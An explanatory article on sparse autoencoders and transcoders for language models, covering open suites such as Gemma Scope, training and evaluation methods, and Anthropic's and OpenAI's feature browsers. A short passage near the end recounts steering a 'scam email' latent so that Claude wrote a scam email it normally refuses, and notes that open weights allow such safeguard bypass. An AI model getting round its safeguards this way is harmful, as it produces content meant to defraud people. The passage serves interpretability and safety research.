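# Open sparse autoencoder suites for open-weight language models, from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to Qwen-Scope

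## What a sparse autoencoder is and what can be released with it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions are active on texts that share something recognisable, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output.

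Since 2024, several groups have trained SAEs on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and have published the SAEs for others to use. A suite is a set of SAEs for one model family, trained by one method and released together. The main suites are Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, Goodfire's Llama autoencoders, and Qwen-Scope. Sharing them makes sense because most groups outside industry cannot afford to train a whole suite. Anthropic and OpenAI instead used web pages to present what they had found in their closed models.

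### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the list has 3,584 entries and passes through 42 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks read the list, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. The numbers for one token at one place in the model form an activation vector.

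The individual numbers in such a vector are often hard to interpret. Inside an MLP block, each number is the output of a neuron. Some neurons stand for a single concept, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that these seem to be rare in large language models, and that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. Individual numbers are even harder to interpret in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next weights would give exactly the same model with entirely different numbers.

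Their explanation is that a model represents concepts, or features, as directions in activation space, and that it has more features than the space has dimensions. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting overlap superposition. They demonstrated it in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

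Representing more features than there are neurons makes the features interfere with each other. If features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from the readings of the two far corners. Setting negative values to zero removes the negative errors but leaves the positive ones. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks, and SAEs rest on the assumption that enough of it does.

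### Encoding and decoding

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of very many, one can try to learn the list of directions from data. An SAE does so in two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an activation vector x goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each unit of the dictionary. The dot product of x with a row is high when x points along the pattern in that row, and adding the bias b_enc gives the unit's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by the matching column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and adds the results and b_dec to produce x̂, an approximation of x. During training, an optimiser adjusts both matrices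 and both biases to bring x̂ close to x, while the language model stays frozen.

Lieberum and colleagues call one such unit, with its encoder row and decoder column, a latent. They keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to infer "the model has a concept of percent signs" from "the SAE has a unit that fires on percent signs", even though the claim about the model needs separate evidence.

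An SAE's width is its number of latents, which is far larger than the length of x. One common width in Gemma Scope is 131,072 (2 to the power 17), about 37 times the 3,584 entries of a Gemma 2 9B vector. At that width, the encoder and decoder matrices each contain 131,072 × 3,584, or roughly 470 million, parameters. The biases and thresholds add only about a quarter of a million. An SAE for one place in one layer therefore has about 940 million parameters, a tenth as many as Gemma 2 9B, and takes up about 3.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

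### Three rules for which latents stay active

The autoencoder's sparsity comes from σ and the training penalty used with it. The first SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimised the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of all latent activations. A larger λ produces more zeros.

The L1 penalty has a known defect. It grows with the size of an activation rather than depending only on whether the latent is active, so training shrinks every active latent below the value that would reconstruct x best. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) dropped the penalty.

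A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, and training minimises only the squared error.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. This activation function gives each latent its own learned threshold. Pre-activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. The sparsity penalty is λ times the number of active latents, however strongly they activate. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow. The paper therefore estimates the slope of the average loss from the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around each threshold.

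A toy case makes the difference plain. Suppose an SAE has three latents, and on some token their pre-activations are 2.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

- Plain ReLU leaves all three active.
- TopK with K = 1 leaves only the first, at 2.9.
- JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 leaves two, at 2.9 and 0.4, and the reconstruction is 2.9 times the first direction plus 0.4 times the second, plus the bias.

ReLU could also set the third latent to zero if training lowered every bias by 0.3. The activations would then be 2.6, 0.1 and 0. The same two latents are active as under JumpReLU, but the second activation is three quarters smaller, which makes the reconstruction worse. For another token with pre-activations 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, TopK still keeps one latent, because it always keeps one, while JumpReLU keeps none. Whether a latent fires under TopK depends on the other latents, whereas JumpReLU treats each latent independently,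 so the number of active latents varies from token to token.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one place in a model, but not how the model computed it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a relative of the SAE, the transcoder, to describe that computation. It has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, which makes it a wide, sparse substitute for the block.

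Its use is in tracing circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a particular behaviour. Suppose a latent before an MLP block fires on Polish surnames, and a latent after the block fires too. With SAEs on both sides, the path between them runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure the influence on one text, but the measurement holds for that text only, and an English surname might set off the later latent just as well. With transcoders, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one, at the same token, is a product of two factors:

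(activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the activation depends on the text, because the dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier latent has an activation of 3, that latent contributes 1.5 to the later one's pre-activation. On a text where its activation is 0, it contributes nothing. Attention carries influence between tokens, and Dunefsky and colleagues use a separate formula for this influence that does depend on the input.

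They also checked whether a transcoder's latents are harder to understand than an SAE's. They mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of the small open model Pythia-410M, and judged each latent without knowing which of the two it came from. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are easier to understand, but the results suggest that they are no harder. Later work extends transcoders across layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders and notes the alternative of cross-layer transcoders, whose latents also help predict the outputs of later MLPs. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, along with crosscoders, which share one set of latents among several layers.

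*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) complicates the case for transcoders. It examines 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and finds that many latents are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same encoder and decoder directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 transcoders, these copies account for 57.9% of latent activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Neurons are still polysemantic over their full activation range, but at their strongest activations they are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. The older view that neurons are the wrong unit therefore looks too strong for late layers. Copies are much rarer in early layers, and the learned dictionaries are still clearly better for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases.

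### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Researchers judge a dictionary first by three numbers.

**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case above, TopK has an L0 of 1 by construction. JumpReLU also has an L0 of 1, because two latents are active on one token and none on the other.

**Delta loss** is the increase in the language model's prediction loss on the same text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation. Zero would be perfect. For a transcoder, the transcoder's output replaces the MLP block's output.

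**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** measures the reconstruction alone. It is the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean.

FVU and delta loss do not always agree. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream had roughly the same FVU as those on attention or MLP outputs, but a consistently higher delta loss. They conjecture that a small error in the residual stream matters more because all later layers take it as input, while a single block contributes only a small part of it. In a sharper example, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP block and trained one linear map to correct the output. This reconstructed the block's output less accurately than transcoders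 did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour, which is a good reason not to rank dictionaries by FVU alone.

There is a tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity. An SAE could reconstruct x almost perfectly if every latent were allowed to fire, but no one could interpret a sum of 131,072 terms, and an SAE with no active latents can only return a constant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that raising K from 32 to 80 lowered the FVU from 0.138 to 0.098 for TopK SAEs of width 16,384 on GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019. Greater width also improves fidelity at a given L0, but the extra latents may just divide existing ones more finely. No single setting is correct, so Lieberum and colleagues released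 several SAEs with different L0 for each place in the model. They also point out that the field has no agreed measure of quality, and none of the three numbers measures whether a latent's label is accurate.

### What a developer can publish

At minimum, a developer can release a feature browser, a web page that shows the texts on which each latent fires, often with a label for the latent. Readers can judge whether a label fits the examples shown, but they cannot test their own sentences or see latents and examples that the developer left out. Anthropic published pages like this for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did for GPT-4.

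A hosted interface lets visitors submit text and see which latents fire. It may also allow steering, which is adding or removing a latent's direction while the model runs to change what it writes. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, hosts an interactive demo of Gemma Scope. A hosted interface runs on the operator's machines, so visitors can use only the tools the operator has built, and only while the service is running.

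Downloadable weights remove both limits, provided that the language model is open-weight too, since a dictionary can't produce new activations without its model. With both, a researcher can compute any latent on any text, splice reconstructions into the model, recompute delta loss, or steer the model. They can also compare decoder directions without running anything. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations during training, then folded the scaling into the released weights so that users can feed in raw activations. They released the SAEs under a permissive licence (CC-BY-4.0), although the Gemma 2 models have a custom licence.

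The fullest release adds the training code and a public training corpus, as *Llama Scope* (2024) does for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope's training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, which Google has not published, so outsiders can use its dictionaries freely but cannot rebuild them exactly. Even with the text, retraining a dictionary takes far more work than downloading it. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk to store the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single place in Gemma 2 9B, whereas the finished file takes up a few gigabytes.

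### Two meanings of reproduction

When a paper reports that a certain latent fires on deceptive text, a second group may want to reproduce the finding, and "reproduce" can mean two things.

One way for another group to check a published result is to repeat the analysis with the same SAE. The group downloads the same weights, looks up the same latent by its number, and runs the same texts. No step is random, so the figures should agree up to rounding, and a disagreement points to an error in someone's work. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it cannot show whether a result reflects the language model or one particular training run of the SAE.

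*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise their similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had excellent labels, so label quality does not reliably identify the latents that depend on the seed, and any single SAE probably misses interpretable latents that another run would have found.

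Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not an inventory of the model's true features. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues soften this conclusion somewhat. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a near match in the other runs, comparing only decoder directions. The average was about 75%, but this is hard to compare with the earlier figures because the criterion was looser and the SAEs were narrower. Latents that recurred in nearly every run accounted for most of the reconstruction. Those that almost never recurred fired less often, mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm, even when four times as many were removed. They also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. Longer training reduced their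 share, but only to about 8%.

The activation rule matters as well. At similar sparsity on the same GPT-2 layer, Gerasimov and colleagues obtained the following:

| Rule | L0 | FVU | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

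The rule with the worst reconstruction gives the most repeatable dictionary, so choosing TopK or JumpReLU on fidelity alone means accepting a less repeatable one. Retraining can also reveal a failure that automatic labelling doesn't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic labelling could still produce high scores, but the proportion of recurring latents fell sharply.

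Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the transcoder latents that recur across seeds are copies of neurons. At a width of about 32,000, some 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring latents were neuron copies; at one million, 10,500 of 22,000 were, which is less than half. These counts don't fully support their claim that only neuron copies recur reliably.

Users can rarely see this variation in published suites, which usually contain one training run for each setting. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Another group had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped.

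## Feature browsers for closed models: Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In early 2024, most published SAEs were for small models such as GPT-2, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial one. On 21 May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) presented SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On 6 June, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced an SAE for GPT-4, with the details in a paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Neither company released its language model or these SAEs, but both published feature browsers.

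### How the SAEs were built

Anthropic worked on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using, and trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly for cost, since its vectors are shorter than those inside an MLP block. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The SAEs use ReLU with a slightly modified L1 penalty. Training minimised the average of

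‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

where f_i(x) is the activation of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction and λ is 5. Without the length ‖d_i‖ in the penalty, training could divide every activation by ten and make every decoder direction ten times as long. The penalty would fall by 90% and the reconstruction would not change at all. All three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

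OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on a later layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Its researchers wanted a layer that represented many concepts but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained their widest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Each passage was only 64 tokens long, which they acknowledge may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

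Widths like these overstate how many latents a dictionary uses, because some stop firing during training. Both companies counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens.

| Model | Width | Dead latents | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
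| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's SAE has more live latents than Anthropic's widest one, though it is about half as wide. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* credits two training changes. Each latent's encoder row starts parallel to its decoder column, and an extra loss term trains the most promising dead latents to predict the error the live ones leave. In tests with neither change, up to 90% of latents died.

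OpenAI also reported fidelity in terms of pretraining compute, which is easier to interpret than a raw loss. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a scale used in earlier work, where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the original loss. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores close to 100%, so the compute figure is less misleading.

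A formula in the paper suggests how far extra width would help. For GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, K of them active, trained until they stop improving, the researchers fitted

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

With K = 128 and 16 million latents, this comes to about 0.055 + 0.177, or 0.23. Adding latents shrinks only the 0.055, so the formula predicts that almost 18% of the variance will remain unexplained at this sparsity, whatever the width. The researchers had not expected this floor and suspect that part of the activations is unstructured noise. The 16-million-latent SAE was too expensive to train to convergence, so the formula describes a better-trained SAE than the one they had.

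Neither company claimed to have found every concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34M SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it came up in text. As a rule of thumb, an SAE with N live latents had an even chance of including a concept that appears once in N tokens. For the 34M SAE, that was about once in 12 million tokens. An even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require around a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They estimated that finding every concept in every layer would take much more computing power than training the language model had.

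### What each company released

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model weights | Withheld | Withheld | Already public |
| SAE weights | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
| Feature browser | Released | Released | Released |

OpenAI released code and a full suite of downloadable SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 entries. Other groups can use them to repeat much of the paper's analysis on GPT-2, but for GPT-4 they have only the viewer, which covers the 16-million-latent SAE. OpenAI did not release the narrower GPT-4 SAEs it trained for comparison.

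Anthropic published its training equations and main settings, transcripts of its steering experiments, and an interactive map of related latents. An appendix lists about 90 latents that might matter for safety, with their numbers and short descriptions, on subjects such as deception, backdoors in code and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues did not state the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. They also withheld the examples for one latent, which activates on texts about drugs, violence and abuse, because they found the content too unpleasant to link to.

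The example texts in Anthropic's browser come from two public collections, The Pile (without its "books3" part) and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's training data. Neither includes the human-and-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude. A latent's page may therefore be a poor guide to what the latent does in a conversation with Claude, the setting that matters most to users.

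### What a browser page shows

Anthropic gives each latent a code, such as 34M/31164353, that combines the SAE's approximate width with the latent's number. The entry for that latent shows short passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Token backgrounds range from white (no activation) to orange (strongest activation). The paper prints a few of the 20 passages that activate a latent most, and clicking the code in the web version opens a larger random sample. Anthropic also sampled passages from equal bands of activation strength between zero and the maximum.

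The map places latents close together when their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. The neighbourhoods also show that wider SAEs split concepts into more latents. One latent for San Francisco in the 1M SAE corresponds to two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE.

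OpenAI's viewer likewise shows documents on which a latent fires. One GPT-4 latent fires on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Its examples include a programmer's complaint that every system has warts and a sermon on churches that have become warped. The blogger Willison called the viewer "the most fun part of this release" in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. It also lets readers quickly check whether a label is plausible. OpenAI cautioned that many latents fire with no clear pattern, or on texts unrelated to the concept they usually seem to encode.

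### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

Passages on a page show when a latent fires, but not whether it has any effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues tested this by steering. They split each activation vector x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error x − x̂, fixed one latent's activation at a chosen value c, and left the error as it was. Because the reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, the whole operation comes down to

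x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

They made this change at every token and let the later layers run as usual. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they set c to ten times its highest observed activation in the SAE's training data. If that maximum were 4, c would be 40, and the formula would add 40 times the latent's direction at a token where the latent was inactive and 36 times at a token where its activation was already 4. With c at ten times the maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

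The result is good evidence for the label because it is largely independent of the evidence Anthropic based the label on. Anthropic had used texts where the latent fires, while the steering worked on a prompt where the latent was inactive. Steering the latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum activation similarly made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

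However, ten times the maximum is far above anything the model produces by itself. The experiment shows what the direction can do when exaggerated, but is weaker evidence of its role in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values beyond the observed range. They suspect this is because related latents normally fire together and they were changing only one. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

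### Precision and recall

How much of this can a reader check with the browser alone? Suppose a latent labelled "bridges" fires on 1,000 tokens in some collection of text, and 950 of those tokens are about bridges. Suppose also that the collection has 5,000 tokens about bridges in all. Then

precision = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

recall = 950 / 5,000 = 19%

The label is right nearly every time the latent fires, and yet the latent misses four fifths of what the label describes.

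A browser gives fair evidence about precision. If 19 of 20 randomly chosen passages fit the label, the estimate is 95%, though with so few passages the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The sample needs to be random. If a different latent fires strongly on 100 tokens, all about bridges, and weakly on 900, half of them about bridges, the strongest examples would suggest a precision of 100%, but the real figure is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. Showing equal numbers of strong and weak examples would still overestimate it, because their simple average is 75%.

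Anthropic's own tests show the same decline at low activation strengths. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents matched the latent's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels closely, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the scores don't generalize to a typical latent.

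A feature browser provides almost no information about recall. In the bridge example, recall is low because the latent does not fire on 4,050 tokens, and a page of firing examples omits all of them. Anthropic's texts come from public collections, so a reader could search these for passages about bridges. But the browser shows only a sample of the passages on which a latent fires, so a passage may be missing because the latent did not fire on it or because the sample did not include it. Finding out which requires running the passage through the model and the SAE.

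Anthropic found recall, which it calls sensitivity, harder to measure than precision, because collecting texts about a concept without bias is difficult and a latent may stand for something narrower than its label suggests. For example, each of the eleven San Francisco latents could be perfectly precise and still miss most mentions of the city. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It had the highest average activation of any latent in every case. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the sentences name the bridge outright.

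*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round. It measures how well the label predicts the latent, so the bridge label would have a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%. The paper's example is a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case in which the latent fires, but also many in which it doesn't. Measuring that error with GPT-4 as the predictor was too expensive, so OpenAI's researchers used a cheaper method that describes a latent by short token patterns, and reported results for GPT-2 small.

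### Experiments that need the model

Anthropic's work on a latent for errors in code shows how much readers lose when they cannot try new prompts. The latent fired on a misspelt variable in Python, so it could have been detecting typos in general or only typos in Python. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on a similar typo in English prose. It also fired on a division by zero, which contains no typo. They concluded only after these tests that the latent represented errors in code more generally.

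Outsiders also cannot steer the model, so they depend on the transcripts that the company chose to publish. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error latent to minus five times its maximum, Claude rewrote a faulty function correctly. They note that this was sensitive to the details of the prompt, but outsiders cannot check how often it works.

Ablation means setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in the output. Anthropic gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The latents that contributed most to "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. To avoid a separate run for every latent, the researchers also used an approximation called attribution:

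attribution = activation × (decoder direction · gradient)

The gradient here measures how the difference between the scores for "sad" and "happy" changes with the activation vector. On two such prompts, the correlation with the measured effect of ablation was about 0.81 for attribution but only 0.12 for activation alone. Browser pages mainly show activations, so they are a weak guide to which latents affect an answer.

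Anthropic and OpenAI each worked at only one layer of their model, so even their own researchers could not use these SAEs to trace circuits from latent to latent across layers. Anthropic later went further with attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, as did OpenAI with a study of persona latents in GPT-4o.

Only Anthropic can compare the latents with simpler methods, too. Templeton and colleagues reported that for 82% of a random sample of latents in the 1M SAE, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, and that random latents were easier to interpret than random neurons. They also compared latents with steering vectors, which they made by subtracting the activations on one or two contrasting examples. In seven cases where steering with a latent had worked, the steering vectors did equally well in two and failed in five. This is a weak test of steering vectors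 because the researchers chose cases where latents had succeeded, used very little data to make the vectors, and tuned the vectors' strength by hand. They say that with more examples the vectors might match or beat the latents, which outside researchers could have quickly tested if they had the weights.

### Why companies show latents but keep the weights

Still, unlike the open releases, the browsers showed that SAEs could find recognisable concepts in models that people were paying to use, with dictionaries far wider than those in any open suite. Some findings were also of a new kind. For example, Anthropic trained its SAEs only on text, but many latents also fired on images of the same concept.

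Readers need no special equipment to use a feature browser, but few could have run the SAEs themselves. Anthropic has not said how long Claude's activation vectors are. If they had 3,584 entries, like those of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 33,554,432 latents would have about 240 billion parameters and take up about 960 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. OpenAI had to split its 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts to train it. Releasing the full SAEs for download would mainly have helped well-funded groups, although anyone could have used a small selection of latents.

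Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic write that they omit Claude 3 Sonnet's size and the units on plots because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". SAE weights would reveal some of the same information, since each decoder direction has as many entries as the model's residual stream has dimensions. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the GPT-4 SAE.

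Safety is a strong reason to withhold the language model's weights and a weaker reason to withhold the SAE's. Claude normally refuses to write an email asking a stranger for money, but with the latent for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one asking for a million dollars. Anyone with both sets of weights could bypass the model's safeguards this way. The SAE alone would not be enough, because steering requires control over the model's activations. Users of an open-weight model already have that control and can also remove safeguards by further training, so publishing an SAE for it adds much less risk.

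## Gemma Scope: every layer of Gemma 2

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2, which anyone can download. Lieberum and colleagues considered full coverage essential for circuit analysis. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each covered a single layer of a model that outsiders could not run.

### What the suite contains

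Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer. The first is the outputs of all the attention heads, joined into one vector, before the linear map that mixes them. The second is the MLP block's output after its last normalisation step. The third is the residual stream just after the MLP block adds its output. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 20 is the twenty-first.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers and sites | Widths | SAEs |
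|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | All 26 layers, three sites | 16,384 and 65,536 | 156 |
| 2B base | Layer 12, residual stream | 32,768; 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 | 4 |
| 2B base | Layers 5, 12 and 19, residual stream | 1,048,576 | 3 |
| 9B base | All 42 layers, three sites | 16,384 and 131,072 | 252 |
| 9B base | Layer 20, residual stream | 32,768; 65,536; 262,144; 524,288 | 4 |
| 9B base | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 1,048,576 | 3 |
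| 27B base | Layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 131,072 | 3 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 | 6 |

The rows add up to 431 SAEs with about 34 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Each SAE comes in several versions with different L0, which brings the total to over 2,000. The suite also includes one set of transcoders, for the MLP blocks of the 2B model.

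### How training sets the thresholds

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. The coefficient λ acts as a price: using a latent on a token pays off only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ.

The thresholds are the hard part, because the loss changes in jumps as they move. Averaged over all text, however, the jumps form a smooth curve, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope for latent i:

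slope = (average of I_i at the threshold − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)

Here θ_i is the threshold, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. I_i measures how much the squared error would grow if the SAE dropped an activation that barely reaches the threshold.

Training estimates this slope from the pre-activations in a batch of N tokens that fall within a window of width ε around θ_i:

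estimated slope = (1 / Nε) × sum of (I_i − λ) over the tokens in the window

A straight-through estimator lets ordinary training software compute this number. The SAE still uses the true step, on or off, to compute its output. When the software works backwards to find the slopes, it replaces the step's slope with −1/ε inside the window and 0 outside.

For example, suppose λ is 0.001, ε is 0.001 and a latent's threshold is 0.05. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, two have pre-activations inside the window, and d_i · (x − x̂) is 0.03 for the first and 0.006 for the second. I_i is then 0.003 and 0.0006, and the estimated slope is (0.002 − 0.0004) / 4.096, or about 0.0004. Because the slope is positive, the optimiser lowers the threshold, so the latent fires slightly more often. The threshold settles where dropping a borderline activation would increase the reconstruction loss by λ on average.

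The penalty acts only on the thresholds. The encoder, decoder and biases learn only from the reconstruction error, much as they do in a TopK SAE. If the window ε is too large, the estimate includes pre-activations that are not borderline, which reduces fidelity. A window that is too small makes the estimate so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. Raw activation lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Lieberum and colleagues first scaled the activations at each site to a mean squared length of 1, which let them use ε = 0.001 everywhere.

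With this method, L0 results from training and isn't set directly. At each location, the team trained several SAEs with different values of λ and measured the resulting L0, which is why the files have names such as "average_l0_71".

### Storage and computing power

A residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each. For the 8 billion tokens on which most of the SAEs trained, that makes

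8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes (TiB)

for one site in one layer. If all three sites had vectors of this length, the 42 layers would need about 12.8 pebibytes (PiB), where 1 PiB is 1,024 TiB. The same sum for the 2B model, with 2,304 numbers per vector and 26 layers, gives 5.1 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues put the total for both models at about 17 PiB. They saved about 20 PiB altogether, since the widest SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens and the 27B model needed storage too.

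The team stored activations on disk rather than running Gemma 2 again whenever an SAE needed data. Each location in the model needed SAEs of several widths and sparsity levels, and the team wanted to be able to retrain any of them later. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They note that generating activations as needed is the better choice for a group that has little disk space or slow disks, or that knows all its training settings in advance.

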